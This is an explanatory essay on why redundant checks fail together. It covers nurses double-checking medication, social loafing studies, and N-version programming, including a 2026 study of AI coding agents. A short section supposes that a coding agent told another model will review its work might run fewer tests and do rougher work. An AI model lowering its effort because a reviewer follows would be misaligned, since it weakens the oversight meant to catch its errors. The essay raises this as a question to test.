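Where policy required a double check, it made no visible difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with the check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and setting, Westbrook and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. Starting from a 71% error rate, that interval corresponds to a rate between about 61% and 75% with double-checking. The study is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but hard to reconcile with a check that catches half of all errors.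 Errors in double-checked doses were also no less serious than other errors.

The comparison group is a weakness because it contains only 231 doses, some of which had most of a double check. Nurses may also have skipped the required check for reasons that affect the error rate. If they skipped it for doses they found easy, the comparison would understate the benefit of double-checking.

An error rate of 72 per 100 is also more than 200 times the rate in the geriatric trial. Most of that gap must come from what the researchers counted as errors and how they looked for them. A broad definition may include practices that a second nurse would never question. If everyone on a ward injects a drug faster than the manufacturer advises, both nurses will think the injection was fine. That shared habit would be a common cause of the kind engineers worry about, and separate checking would not remove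 it.

The study cannot show whether independent checks work. Observers saw only 43 independent checks across 5,140 doses, so Westbrook and colleagues pooled them with the primed checks.

### When nurses chose to check

Under the policy, nurses could choose whether to double-check the remaining 1,577 doses, which were mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. They asked for a double check on 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 with the check and 37 per 100 without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Wrong doses accounted for most of the difference, at 17 per 100 with the check and 29 per 100 without it. Only seven of these checks were independent, so if the checks did prevent errors, nearly all of that effect came from primed checks.

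A nurse who asks for help usually has a reason, such as an awkward calculation, and can tell the colleague what to look at. Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the doses nurses chose to have checked were harder than average, and the true benefit is larger than it appears from the figures.

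Nurses also asked for double-checks more often when they were not multitasking. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and experience, but they could not adjust for how careful or rushed a nurse was. A careful nurse with time to spare may make fewer errors and also ask for more double-checks, so double-checking could be associated with fewer errors even if the second nurse catches nothing.

The data are too weak to conclude that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones don't. The two confidence intervals mostly overlap, and a gap as large as the one between 0.71 and 0.89 could easily arise by chance. The medicines also differed.

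### Time and cost

The Sydney observers timed 803 checks, which took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Checks of intravenous medicines averaged 7.9 minutes and other checks 5.5. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, of which 69% needed a check. From these figures, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that second checks took 133 nursing hours a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year. The estimate leaves out the time spent finding the second nurse.

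The Sydney figure is 107 hours per 1,000 double-checked doses, about six times the geriatric trial's 17.1 hours. Children's doses often depend on weight and need more preparation, so one figure will not suit every ward. An entry in ISRCTN (2026), a registry of clinical studies, includes an estimate that double-checking costs the National Health Service (NHS) between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year. The entry also includes the Sydney average of 6.4 minutes per check. If the estimate is based on that average, it may be too high for adult wards with simpler medicines.

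### Why checks become primed

Vague rules are one possible reason. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All the trusts required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, and 63% required it to be independent. Only 26% explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told the researchers that a nurse will typically ask a colleague "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?"

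Better-worded instructions would probably not be enough to make double-checks independent. The Sydney hospital gave its nurses step-by-step instructions and a flow chart that stressed independence, and they still primed each other almost every time.

Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, observed three children's wards in the north of England for 230 hours. Most medicines there officially needed an independent second check. In practice, one nurse told them, a colleague shows you the bottle, says it is paracetamol and she wants 3 ml, and you say yes or no. This was the quickest way to get the two signatures the rule required.

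Working conditions on the wards made slower checks difficult. The rooms for preparing medicines were too small for everyone who needed them, and on one ward a computer trolley took up the space a second nurse needed. Nurses therefore did most of the preparation at the nurses' station, where phones, doorbells and parents interrupted them. They also thought some of the rules made no sense. One nurse pointed out that a salbutamol inhaler needed one check, but two once someone attached a plastic spacer.

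Familiarity also weakened the checks. A nurse who had given a child the same dose for three shifts saw no reason to repeat the whole process, assuming that a dose that was right on Wednesday was still right today. That is sensible for the prescription if nobody has changed it, but it doesn't show that today's syringe contains the right amount.

The same reasons appear in other studies. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of them about why nurses follow or drop the rule. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named staff shortages and heavy workloads, and 65% said a second nurse was often unavailable. Nurses were also less likely to check when they knew the patient or the drug well, and more likely when they had little confidence in a colleague.

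Observers at a British children's hospital found that nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time. They calculated the dose independently in fewer than a third of cases, making it the step they skipped most often. ISMP expects this separate calculation to catch arithmetic errors. A hospital that counts second signatures would not notice that the step had been skipped.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that two measures make nurses follow the rule more often: training combined with visual reminders, and audits based on barcode records. Only four studies tested such measures, and their evaluations were limited. The reviewers concluded that independent checks need changes to staffing, workflow and workspace, which cost much more than visual reminders.

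Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer surveyed 274 Swiss nurses for *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (2018). 92% said that the extra safety from double-checking justified the resources, but 28% called it a superficial routine in everyday practice, and 45% said that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check.

### Removing the requirement

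A hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, instead dropped the rule for most high-risk medicines in its children's intensive care unit and went back to single checks. Its team had looked for a hospital with a successful independent double check and found none. The hospital's electronic record system locked the nurse's computer until a second nurse signed. Finding that nurse took an average of 7.5 minutes and as long as 32, the team told the Children's Hospital Association in 2021. The unit kept its existing process for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition, and nurses could still ask a colleague when they had a question.

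In the first year, the error rate for the affected medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. In the full results, which covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months, Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, found no significant difference in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay. A double check had taken 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.9. The share of nurses who favoured single-checking rose from 59% to 94%.

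Reported errors did not jump when the hospital removed the second check, but the second nurse may still have been catching some. This before-and-after study had no comparison ward, so a change in staff, patients or equipment during those 40 months could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

Reported errors are an unreliable measure of this change's effect. Removing the second nurse also removes a witness, so staff might report fewer errors while making just as many. On the other hand, the team encouraged nurses to ask questions, which may have made them more willing to report errors. Deaths and length of stay don't depend on willingness to report, but few medication errors do enough harm to affect them.

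The unit may also have needed a second nurse less than a ward with paper charts would. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) suggests that computers now do most of the dose calculations and that barcode scanning often amounts to a double check. If so, the result applies best to hospitals with the same equipment.

Konwinski's team thought that double-checking might cause errors through social loafing, with the first nurse taking less care because a second nurse will check. They didn't test this, and nurses' accounts are mixed. Of the Swiss nurses, 15% admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said that some colleagues did. But 66% said that a required check made them more vigilant, because they took it to mean that the drug was dangerous.

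### Why nobody has measured harm

The ward studies are hard to combine because a "double check" may mean two separate calculations in one study and a glance at a syringe in another. No trial has tested whether double-checking prevents harm to patients.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that between 1% and 4% of administration errors cause harm. Suppose that nurses make an error in 10% of doses and that 2% of those errors hurt someone, so two doses in every thousand cause harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in harm, researchers would need about 110,000 doses in each group. They would need even more because doses given by the same nurse, or on the same ward, tend to go wrong in similar ways. A trial that counted errors instead could be far smaller, but if most of the errors were trivial, the count could stay the same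 even if double-checking prevented an occasional fatal one.

### The planned trial of single-checking

British researchers are preparing a randomised trial of stopping routine double checks. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes the feasibility study that will come first, in six clinical services across three NHS trusts. According to the ISRCTN registry, enrolment was due to begin in September 2026 and the study should finish in April 2028.

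Each service will change its policy so that one nurse checks most medicines, and remove the second-signature requirement from its electronic system. New and agency nurses can ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation, without doing a full double check. Research nurses will watch 180 to 540 doses before the change and as many after it, and compare them with the patients' charts.

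The feasibility study has no randomised control group, and Fylan and colleagues plan no statistical test of the difference. It is meant to find out whether wards can make the change and whether the measurements work. It should also settle the later trial's non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in errors that the researchers would accept and still call single-checking no worse.

The number of doses a trial needs depends heavily on that margin. If errors occur in 10% of doses, a trial that accepts an increase of up to two percentage points needs about 3,500 doses in each group, while one that accepts only one point needs about 14,000. Neither figure allows for similarities within wards. The wider margin is easier to meet, but it would allow up to one extra error in every 50 doses.

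The wards that stop double-checking will also get training in safe single-checking, better access to drug information and, where feasible, measures to reduce interruptions. If errors stay level in the main trial, the second nurse may have added nothing, or the other improvements may have made up for losing the second check. Hospitals could reasonably adopt the whole package on that evidence. To learn what the second nurse contributes, the trial would need control wards that get the same improvements but keep double-checking.

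Studies also need to judge errors carefully. In the feasibility study, research nurses who watch a dose will also assess it for errors, so unlike the reviewer in Sydney, they will know how the ward checks its medicines.

A randomised trial would make a convincing case for dropping the routine check if it had a narrow margin, used assessors who didn't know which wards double-checked, and found no increase in errors serious enough to hurt someone. If errors clearly rose on the single-checking wards, that would show that primed checks prevent some errors, and hospitals could weigh those errors against the nursing hours the checks take. Either result would be weak evidence about independent checks unless nurses on the control wards did far more of them than the 1% seen in Sydney.

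## Whether two nurses checking separately catch more than one

Nurses on working wards rarely check independently, so researchers have turned to simulations. They plant errors among the medicines, ask nurses to check alone or in pairs, and count the errors the nurses miss. Because they know how many errors they planted, they can calculate a miss rate, which is hard to do on a ward. The drawback is that the nurses know somebody is watching them, and probably suspect that something is wrong with the medicines.

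### Insulin and midazolam

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated adult patient. The researchers randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 pairs to give midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. The scenarios included a wrong dose and a wrong drug.

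Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) noticed the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 in the single-check group (9%). All the double-checking pairs who faced the wrong drug noticed it, compared with 54% in the single-check group. Koyama and colleagues give odds ratios of 5.0 for the dose (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 27.74) and 19.9 for the drug (1.0 to 408.5). The second interval is so wide partly because the numbers were small. The drug results match counts of 11 out of 11 double-checking pairs and 7 out of 13 in the single-check group, which suggests that nearly half of the double-checking pairs never faced the wrong drug.

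The double-checking pairs caught more errors than two independent checkers would be expected to catch. If one checker misses 91% of wrong doses, two independent checkers should both miss about 83%, but the pairs missed only 67%. Independent checkers should both have missed the wrong drug 21% of the time, but the pairs never missed it. Chance could account for both differences. The nurses may also have taken more care with insulin because they knew it was dangerous, regardless of whether the policy required a second check. Koyama and colleagues raise this as the trial's main limitation. The dose error may also have been easier to spot in one drug than in the other.

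Four of the 22 pairs in the single-check group chose to double-check anyway, which would have made the groups more alike. The trial therefore supports the view that a second check helps somewhat, but gives a poor estimate of how much. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still failed to catch the wrong dose.

### The same nurses, alone and in pairs

Westbrook and colleagues published a larger trial in March 2026, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks. The researchers randomised the order of the methods and the sets of medicines. This removes the main problem with the insulin trial, because the nurses used both methods and the choice of drug did not depend on the method.

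The nurses had 640 chances to catch an error across 1,160 doses. They caught 77.7% with an independent double check (95% confidence interval 72.9% to 81.9%) and 66.3% with a single check (60.9% to 71.4%). The detection rate was 17% higher in relative terms with the double check, or 11% higher after statistical adjustment (interval 1% to 21%). Each set of medicines took about five minutes longer with a double check.

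The second nurse reduced the share of errors missed from 33.7% to 22.3%, or by about a third. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) says earlier literature suggested a reduction of about 30%, and the error rate in the 1992 geriatric trial was 29% lower with two nurses. Those earlier checks were ordinary ones, which nurses seldom do independently. The similar reductions don't establish that independence adds little, because the studies involved different medicines and counted errors in different ways.

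ISMP's advice depends on whether two nurses checking separately catch more errors than one nurse, and also on whether they catch more than two nurses checking together. The two simulations can test only the first comparison, because neither had a group that did primed checks.

In the 2026 trial, only experienced nurses caught more errors with an independent double check. They caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with a double check, an adjusted improvement of 26% (interval 11% to 44%). Nurses with less than five years' clinical experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double check, an adjusted fall of 2% (interval from a 14% fall to an 11% rise).

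The comparison by experience was a secondary analysis, so it calls for some caution, but the contrast between the groups is fairly strong. A rough calculation from the two adjusted results suggests that chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. Part of the contrast arises because early-career nurses did better than experienced nurses when checking alone, so the experienced nurses left more errors for a second person to catch. Experienced nurses may have grown used to medicines being right, but the detection rates don't show whether this is why.

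### How far the nurses' misses coincided

The trial's figures allow an estimate of the dependence that Swain and Guttmann had to guess. Squaring the single nurse's miss rate gives the rate at which two independent checkers would both miss an error. If the first nurse checks as well in a pair as alone, dividing the pair's actual miss rate by the single nurse's gives the chance that the second nurse misses an error the first has missed.

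| Nurses | One nurse misses | Independent pair would miss | Pair actually missed | Implied chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3% | 0.66 |
| Experienced | 36.8% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 0.48 |
| Early-career | 27.0% | 7.3% | 33.0% | 1.22 (impossible) |

Across all the nurses, pairs missed almost twice as many errors as they would have if their checks had been independent. This implies a 0.66 chance that the second nurse misses an error the first missed, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.49. THERP's equation for high dependence gives nearly the same chance, 0.67, at this miss rate. For experienced nurses, the implied chance is 0.48, close to the 0.46 for moderate dependence.

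The match with high dependence is partly luck. Given the uncertainty in both miss rates, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85. The 0.66 estimate also uses unadjusted rates. If the adjusted improvement of 11% is nearer the truth, a pair would catch about 74% of errors and the estimate would rise to 0.78. Still, full independence would require a value of 0.34, well below that range.

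An overlap this large means that some published calculations overstate the benefit of double-checking. According to Patient Safety Solutions, ISMP Canada calculated in 2005 that an independent double check would cut an error rate of 5% to 1 in 400, which is 5% of 5%. With an error correlation of 0.49, the rate would be about 1 in 39, which is roughly half the original rate but ten times the rate ISMP Canada calculated.

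Some errors are harder to notice than others, which could explain the whole overlap. Suppose a nurse would miss fewer than 1% of one half of the planted errors, because they were obvious, and 67% of the other half. One nurse would then miss 33.7% on average, and two nurses who never communicated would both miss 22.3%, as in the trial. The real errors probably didn't split so neatly, but large differences in difficulty are plausible. In the insulin trial, the single-check group missed 91% of wrong doses and 46% of wrong drugs.

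When both nurses miss an error because it is hard to spot, keeping them further apart will not help, but telling them what to look for might. Patient Safety Solutions describes a simulation by White and colleagues in which nurses checked outpatient chemotherapy with one of two checklists. Nurses made fewer errors with the list that named each item to compare than with the one that only told them to compare the label with the order. A general reminder to think critically had almost no effect, and nurses caught wrongly programmed pumps equally well with either list.

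A smaller simulation at a British children's hospital found no sign that nurses' misses overlapped. Its 21 nurses missed 27 of 76 problems (36%) when working alone and 5 of 42 (12%) when working in pairs. If their misses were independent, pairs would have missed 13%. But the pairs faced only 42 problems, so their true miss rate could have been between about 5% and 25%, and the result does not contradict the larger trial.

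### Why early-career pairs did no better

The early-career result needs another explanation, because a probability cannot be 1.22. Early-career nurses working alone missed 27.0% of errors, so adding a second checker should leave the miss rate at 27.0% or lower, even if both nurses had identical blind spots. This limit applies whether the second nurse was early-career or experienced, so it does not depend on how the trial classified mixed pairs. If the true miss rate for pairs was 33.0%, the nurses must have checked less well in pairs than alone.

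Westbrook and colleagues compared the share of errors that nurses caught when checking alone with the share they caught as the first checker in an independent pair. Early-career nurses caught a 26% higher share of errors alone, which suggests they caught about 73% alone and 58% as first checkers. Out of every 100 errors, the first nurse would have missed about 42, and the second would have caught only 9 of those.

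If the point estimates are right, working together made both nurses less accurate. A pair misses an error only when both nurses miss it, so each nurse in a pair that misses 33 errors in 100 must miss at least 33, compared with 27 for a nurse working alone.

They may not be right. The overall averages imply that early-career nurses had less than a third of the 640 chances, or roughly 100 under each rule. Their detection rate could have been as high as 75.4% with a double check and as low as 63.6% when working alone. The adjusted fall of 2% is also much smaller than the raw one. The trial does make a large benefit unlikely. Even if detection rose by 11%, the most favourable end of the adjusted interval, the second nurse would still have missed about 70% of what the first missed.

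Westbrook writes that nurses overall were 10% less likely to detect a planted error in pairs than alone, and attributes this to social loafing. The figure presumably refers to the first checker's own detection rate, since the pairs as a whole caught more errors than nurses working alone. If so, some of the apparent overlap in the table comes from reduced effort. A first checker who is 10% less likely to catch an error misses about 40% of them. If reduced effort lowered the second nurse's detection rate by the same amount, and their misses were otherwise independent, the pair would miss 16%. On these assumptions, reduced effort explains almost half of the gap between the expected 11.4% and the actual 22.3%, and an error correlation of about 0.25 would explain the rest.

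But a nurse in a pair could detect fewer errors without putting in less effort. Explaining the task, waiting for the colleague and remembering not to reveal the answer could all distract from the check. An early-career nurse might also notice something odd and keep quiet, which would reduce the number of errors flagged without any loss of attention. Patient Safety Solutions lists deference to authority among the reasons double checks fail, and points out that the authority may be only a colleague's reputation for quick arithmetic. Koyama and colleagues report that observers saw junior nurses defer in this way during the insulin trial.

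Training might help a nurse who stays silent or gets distracted, but loafing would be harder to prevent because it comes from knowing that someone else will check. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure what the nurses did, such as how long they looked at each label, as well as what they reported.

### Whether people loaf in other work

Studies outside hospitals have measured effort more directly. Psychologists first described social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, in simple tasks such as clapping or pulling a rope. It tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who did what, when a colleague is known to be good, and when one person's contribution duplicates another's, as it does by design in a double check.

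Some of the clearest evidence of loafing comes from people who watch the same automated system at the same time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews several such studies. In one, a 2018 study by Cymek, participants could cross-check an automated system's decisions in a simulated chemical plant. People in pairs cross-checked so much less than people working alone that the pair together covered no more decisions than one person. Two earlier aviation studies found that crews of two noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals, but did not measure effort.

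Cymek and Manzey found in 2022 that people doing quality control on chemicals worked as hard in pairs as alone if neither could see the other's result. But the second person checked much less when they could see the ratings of a highly reliable first person. In both cases, the pair still found more defects than one person did. In an older study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

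In experiments from 2024, Cymek looked for the same effect in a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Participants searched blurred images for a hidden letter E by moving a tool that sharpened one small area, so the computer could record how much of each image they searched and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained a target. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner at another computer would search, or had already searched, the same images. The computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the scores of participants who only thought they were working together.

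In the first experiment, partners could not see each other's marks. Cymek found no loafing on any measure. All three groups searched between 87% and 90% of the image area on average, and people who thought they had a partner found slightly more targets than those who worked alone. Combined, the pairs found 70.9% of targets, compared with 39.8% for a person working alone.

Cymek notes that this is higher than the 64.9% expected of two independent people from the solo group. But the participants in pairs also did better individually, finding about 50% and 46% of targets. Two independent people with those rates would find about 73%, slightly more than the pairs did, so the pairs' errors had a small positive correlation of roughly 0.07. Unlike the nurses, who had much more in common, the participants were strangers searching for letters in random noise, with no shared training or ambiguous label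 to mislead them both.

The second experiment was closer to a primed check. The second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from a partner, and for three-quarters of the images those marks were all correct. The last quarter had no marks but contained nine targets. Second searchers found 3.05 of the nine on average, about the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone. They spent less time on each image than first searchers (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds).

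A reliable partner's marks therefore did surprisingly little harm. This may be because the participants had only one task, whereas those in the 2022 study had three at once, and a busy person has more reason to rely on a colleague. A ward nurse is usually closer to the situation in the 2022 study. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of real breast screening, in which radiologists who did not know the first reader's opinion detected marginally more cancers than those who did, but also raised slightly more false alarms. If that holds for nurses, keeping the first nurse's result from the second would bring a small gain.

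The early-career nurses are the exception in this literature, because their performance fell even though the procedure kept the two results apart. One difference is that Cymek's participants were strangers separated by partitions, while the nurses worked with a colleague in the same simulation. Cymek's experiments also had about 20 people in each group, enough to detect a large effect but not a loss of 10%. They are therefore good evidence against a collapse in effort, but weaker evidence against a modest decline like the one Westbrook describes.

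The rarity of targets may matter more for hospitals than any of this. Searchers miss more when targets are rare, and Cymek's solo participants missed 60% of targets even though they had searched almost 90% of the area. The nurses in the 2026 trial had about one chance to catch an error for every two doses. If nurses on a ward expect nearly every syringe to be right, both checks may be worse there than in simulations.

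### Agents that know a reviewer follows

An AI agent and its reviewer can miss the same errors without any loafing, because some errors are hard for both. An agent might also do worse work because it expects a review, but that is a separate problem. The usual explanation for loafing in people is that they see little point in effort that nobody will credit to them or that a colleague will duplicate anyway. A language model may not have the same motives.

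The behaviour could still carry over, since a model's output depends on everything in its instructions. People often hand in rougher drafts when they know an editor will go over them, and language models learn from what people write. A coding agent told that another model will review its change might run fewer tests before handing it over. Telling the agent about the review could also make it more careful. In Cymek's second experiment, people who searched first and knew that a partner would see their marks spent more time on each image than people working alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

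In the closest human parallel, a materials inspection study that Cymek describes, people looked for cracks and pores in ultrasound images of a copper part. Those who thought a second inspector would check after them found about as many flaws as those who worked alone. This is mildly reassuring about people, but it is weak evidence about software agents.

Developers could test an agent the way Westbrook and colleagues tested their first checkers. They would give it identical tasks with and without a notice that a reviewer will check its work, and count its errors before any review. Even a small rise in errors would cancel part of the reviewer's benefit. Unlike hospitals, developers can also hide the review by leaving it out of the agent's instructions. This works only if the agent doesn't find out some other way, such as by reading review comments on earlier changes.

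## Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

Shared failure is easier to measure in software than on a hospital ward, because a researcher can run dozens of programs on the same million inputs, compare every answer with a reference, and record which programs fail together. Engineers started doing this in the 1980s to test N-version programming, in which a system runs several separately written versions of a program and takes the majority answer.

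The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates therefore hoped to save on testing by comparing the outputs of two versions and trusting any answer they agreed on. One proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

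Knight and Leveson (1986) doubted that separately written programs would fail independently. They suspected that people make the same mistakes on a hard problem even if they never speak to each other, and they designed an experiment to test this, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

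Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 points from a radar and evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

The students all wrote in Pascal from the same specification and the same 15 worked examples, with instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults they were looking for. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through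 several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. That is about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities wrote programs that failed on the same inputs, so the overlap did not come from sharing a teacher. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

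### Same mistakes and same difficult inputs

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to faults in the code. In some cases, different students had made equivalent logical errors. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This error made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

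In other cases the mistakes were different but caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Bishop describes one way this can happen. Many of the launch conditions are true if any set of points satisfies them, so a program that misjudges one set can give the wrong answer only when no other set satisfies the condition.

Suppose that happens on one input in ten. Two programs with unrelated mistakes each misjudge 1% of inputs, so each visibly fails on 0.1%. If those failures were independent, they would coincide on one input in a million. But both mistakes can show only on the same tenth of the inputs. Within that tenth, both programs are wrong on one input in 10,000, so they visibly fail together on ten inputs in a million overall. Bishop estimates that this effect could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred in the launch task, and thinks the task may be something of a worst case.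 A tenfold excess could therefore arise without any shared misunderstanding, although Brilliant and colleagues found that some of the students did share one.

### The dispute with the method's defenders

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, rejected the experiment, as did three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual process with classroom programmers, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They cited a UCLA study in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

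Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. UCLA had not published failure rates for its programs or a test of independence. A NASA research team that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs written by a similar process, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

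They also doubted that the UCLA programs differed much. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, while theirs stated only what the program had to do. As for the use of classroom programmers, one Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that participant's program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student who had none.

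Knight and Leveson had the stronger case about independence, because their critics had no failure data to counter theirs. The critics had a point about quality, though. Bishop reports a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process and far more acceptance testing, after which 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Any majority vote among those programs would have outvoted the one faulty version. This result supports N-version programming, but it supports testing at least as strongly, since almost any one of those programs would have worked alone.

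Both sides sometimes argued as if independence decided whether the method was worth using. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reported in *Modelling software design diversity* that the average group of three programs from the 1986 experiment was an order of magnitude more reliable than the average single program. Some groups of three were considerably worse than some single programs.

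### How uneven difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work does not lead to independent failures. They define the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the proportion of all the programs teams might write for a given specification that fail on x. If we pick two of these programs separately at random, the failure of one on a particular input x gives no information about whether the other fails on it, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

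A user doesn't know which input will come next, so the overall probability is the average of θ² across inputs. By the definition of variance, that is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so two programs written separately by the same kind of process can at best fail independently. This happens only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true of real work.

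Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times as many. The first program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the second program fails half the time instead of one time in 200. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5 in the joint-miss formula. Two nurses who never communicate can miss the same planted errors for the same reason.

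Eckhardt and Lee also derived the failure rate of a majority vote, which for three programs is 3θ² − 2θ³ on an input of difficulty θ. When θ is one half, this is also one half, so in the example a vote among three programs is no better than one program. On inputs on which more than half of all programs fail, the vote fails more often than a single program.

In this example, two programs can do better than three if the system stops when they disagree. Both programs are wrong on 0.25% of inputs, half the failure rate of a single program. Swedish State Railways used this arrangement to control signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed.

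The model is more useful for explaining joint failures than for predicting them. Estimating θ for a new project would require many separately written programs for the same task, and a project that had them would have little need for the estimate. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the reliability of the combined system and cannot calculate it from the reliability of the parts.

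### Beating independence with different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program comes from the same pool, so every team finds the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods. An input then has one difficulty, θ_A, for programs written by method A and another, θ_B, for programs written by method B. The probability that one program of each kind fails is

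P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, a program from A and a program from B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half the programs written by method A to fail, and a different 1% do the same for method B. Each program fails on 0.5% of inputs on average, but the two never fail together. If the same 1% is hard for both methods, the two programs fail together on 0.25% of inputs.

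Mixing methods carries little risk if they are about equally reliable. Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that programs written by methods A and B fail on a given input. θ_A × θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B², so the rate at which a mixed pair fails together is at most the average of the rates for two programs from A and two from B. A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs from A if method B is much less reliable.

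Some evidence suggests that failures can be negatively correlated. Bishop describes an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to protect a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up, researchers switched the faults on individually and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs caused joint failures far less often than chance would produce. In these pairs, one fault could only produce a wrong "yes" and the other only a wrong "no" for the same value, so the two programs could never both be wrong at once. Nobody had planned this, and other pairs caused joint failures far more often than chance, mostly because of problems in the shared specification.

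A developer who wants this benefit has to find methods that tend to fail on different inputs, and the theory gives little help with that. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for dividing methods among three programs that vote. Switching to another programming language or another company's coding agent might be enough, or it might only change how the same mistake is written in the code.

### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

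In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by giving Knight and Leveson's task to AI coding agents. They used the original specification word for word, with 15 worked examples. Five agent systems (Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 language models between them. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations.

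Forty-eight of the 69 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Twelve never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including all 11 from Codex. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

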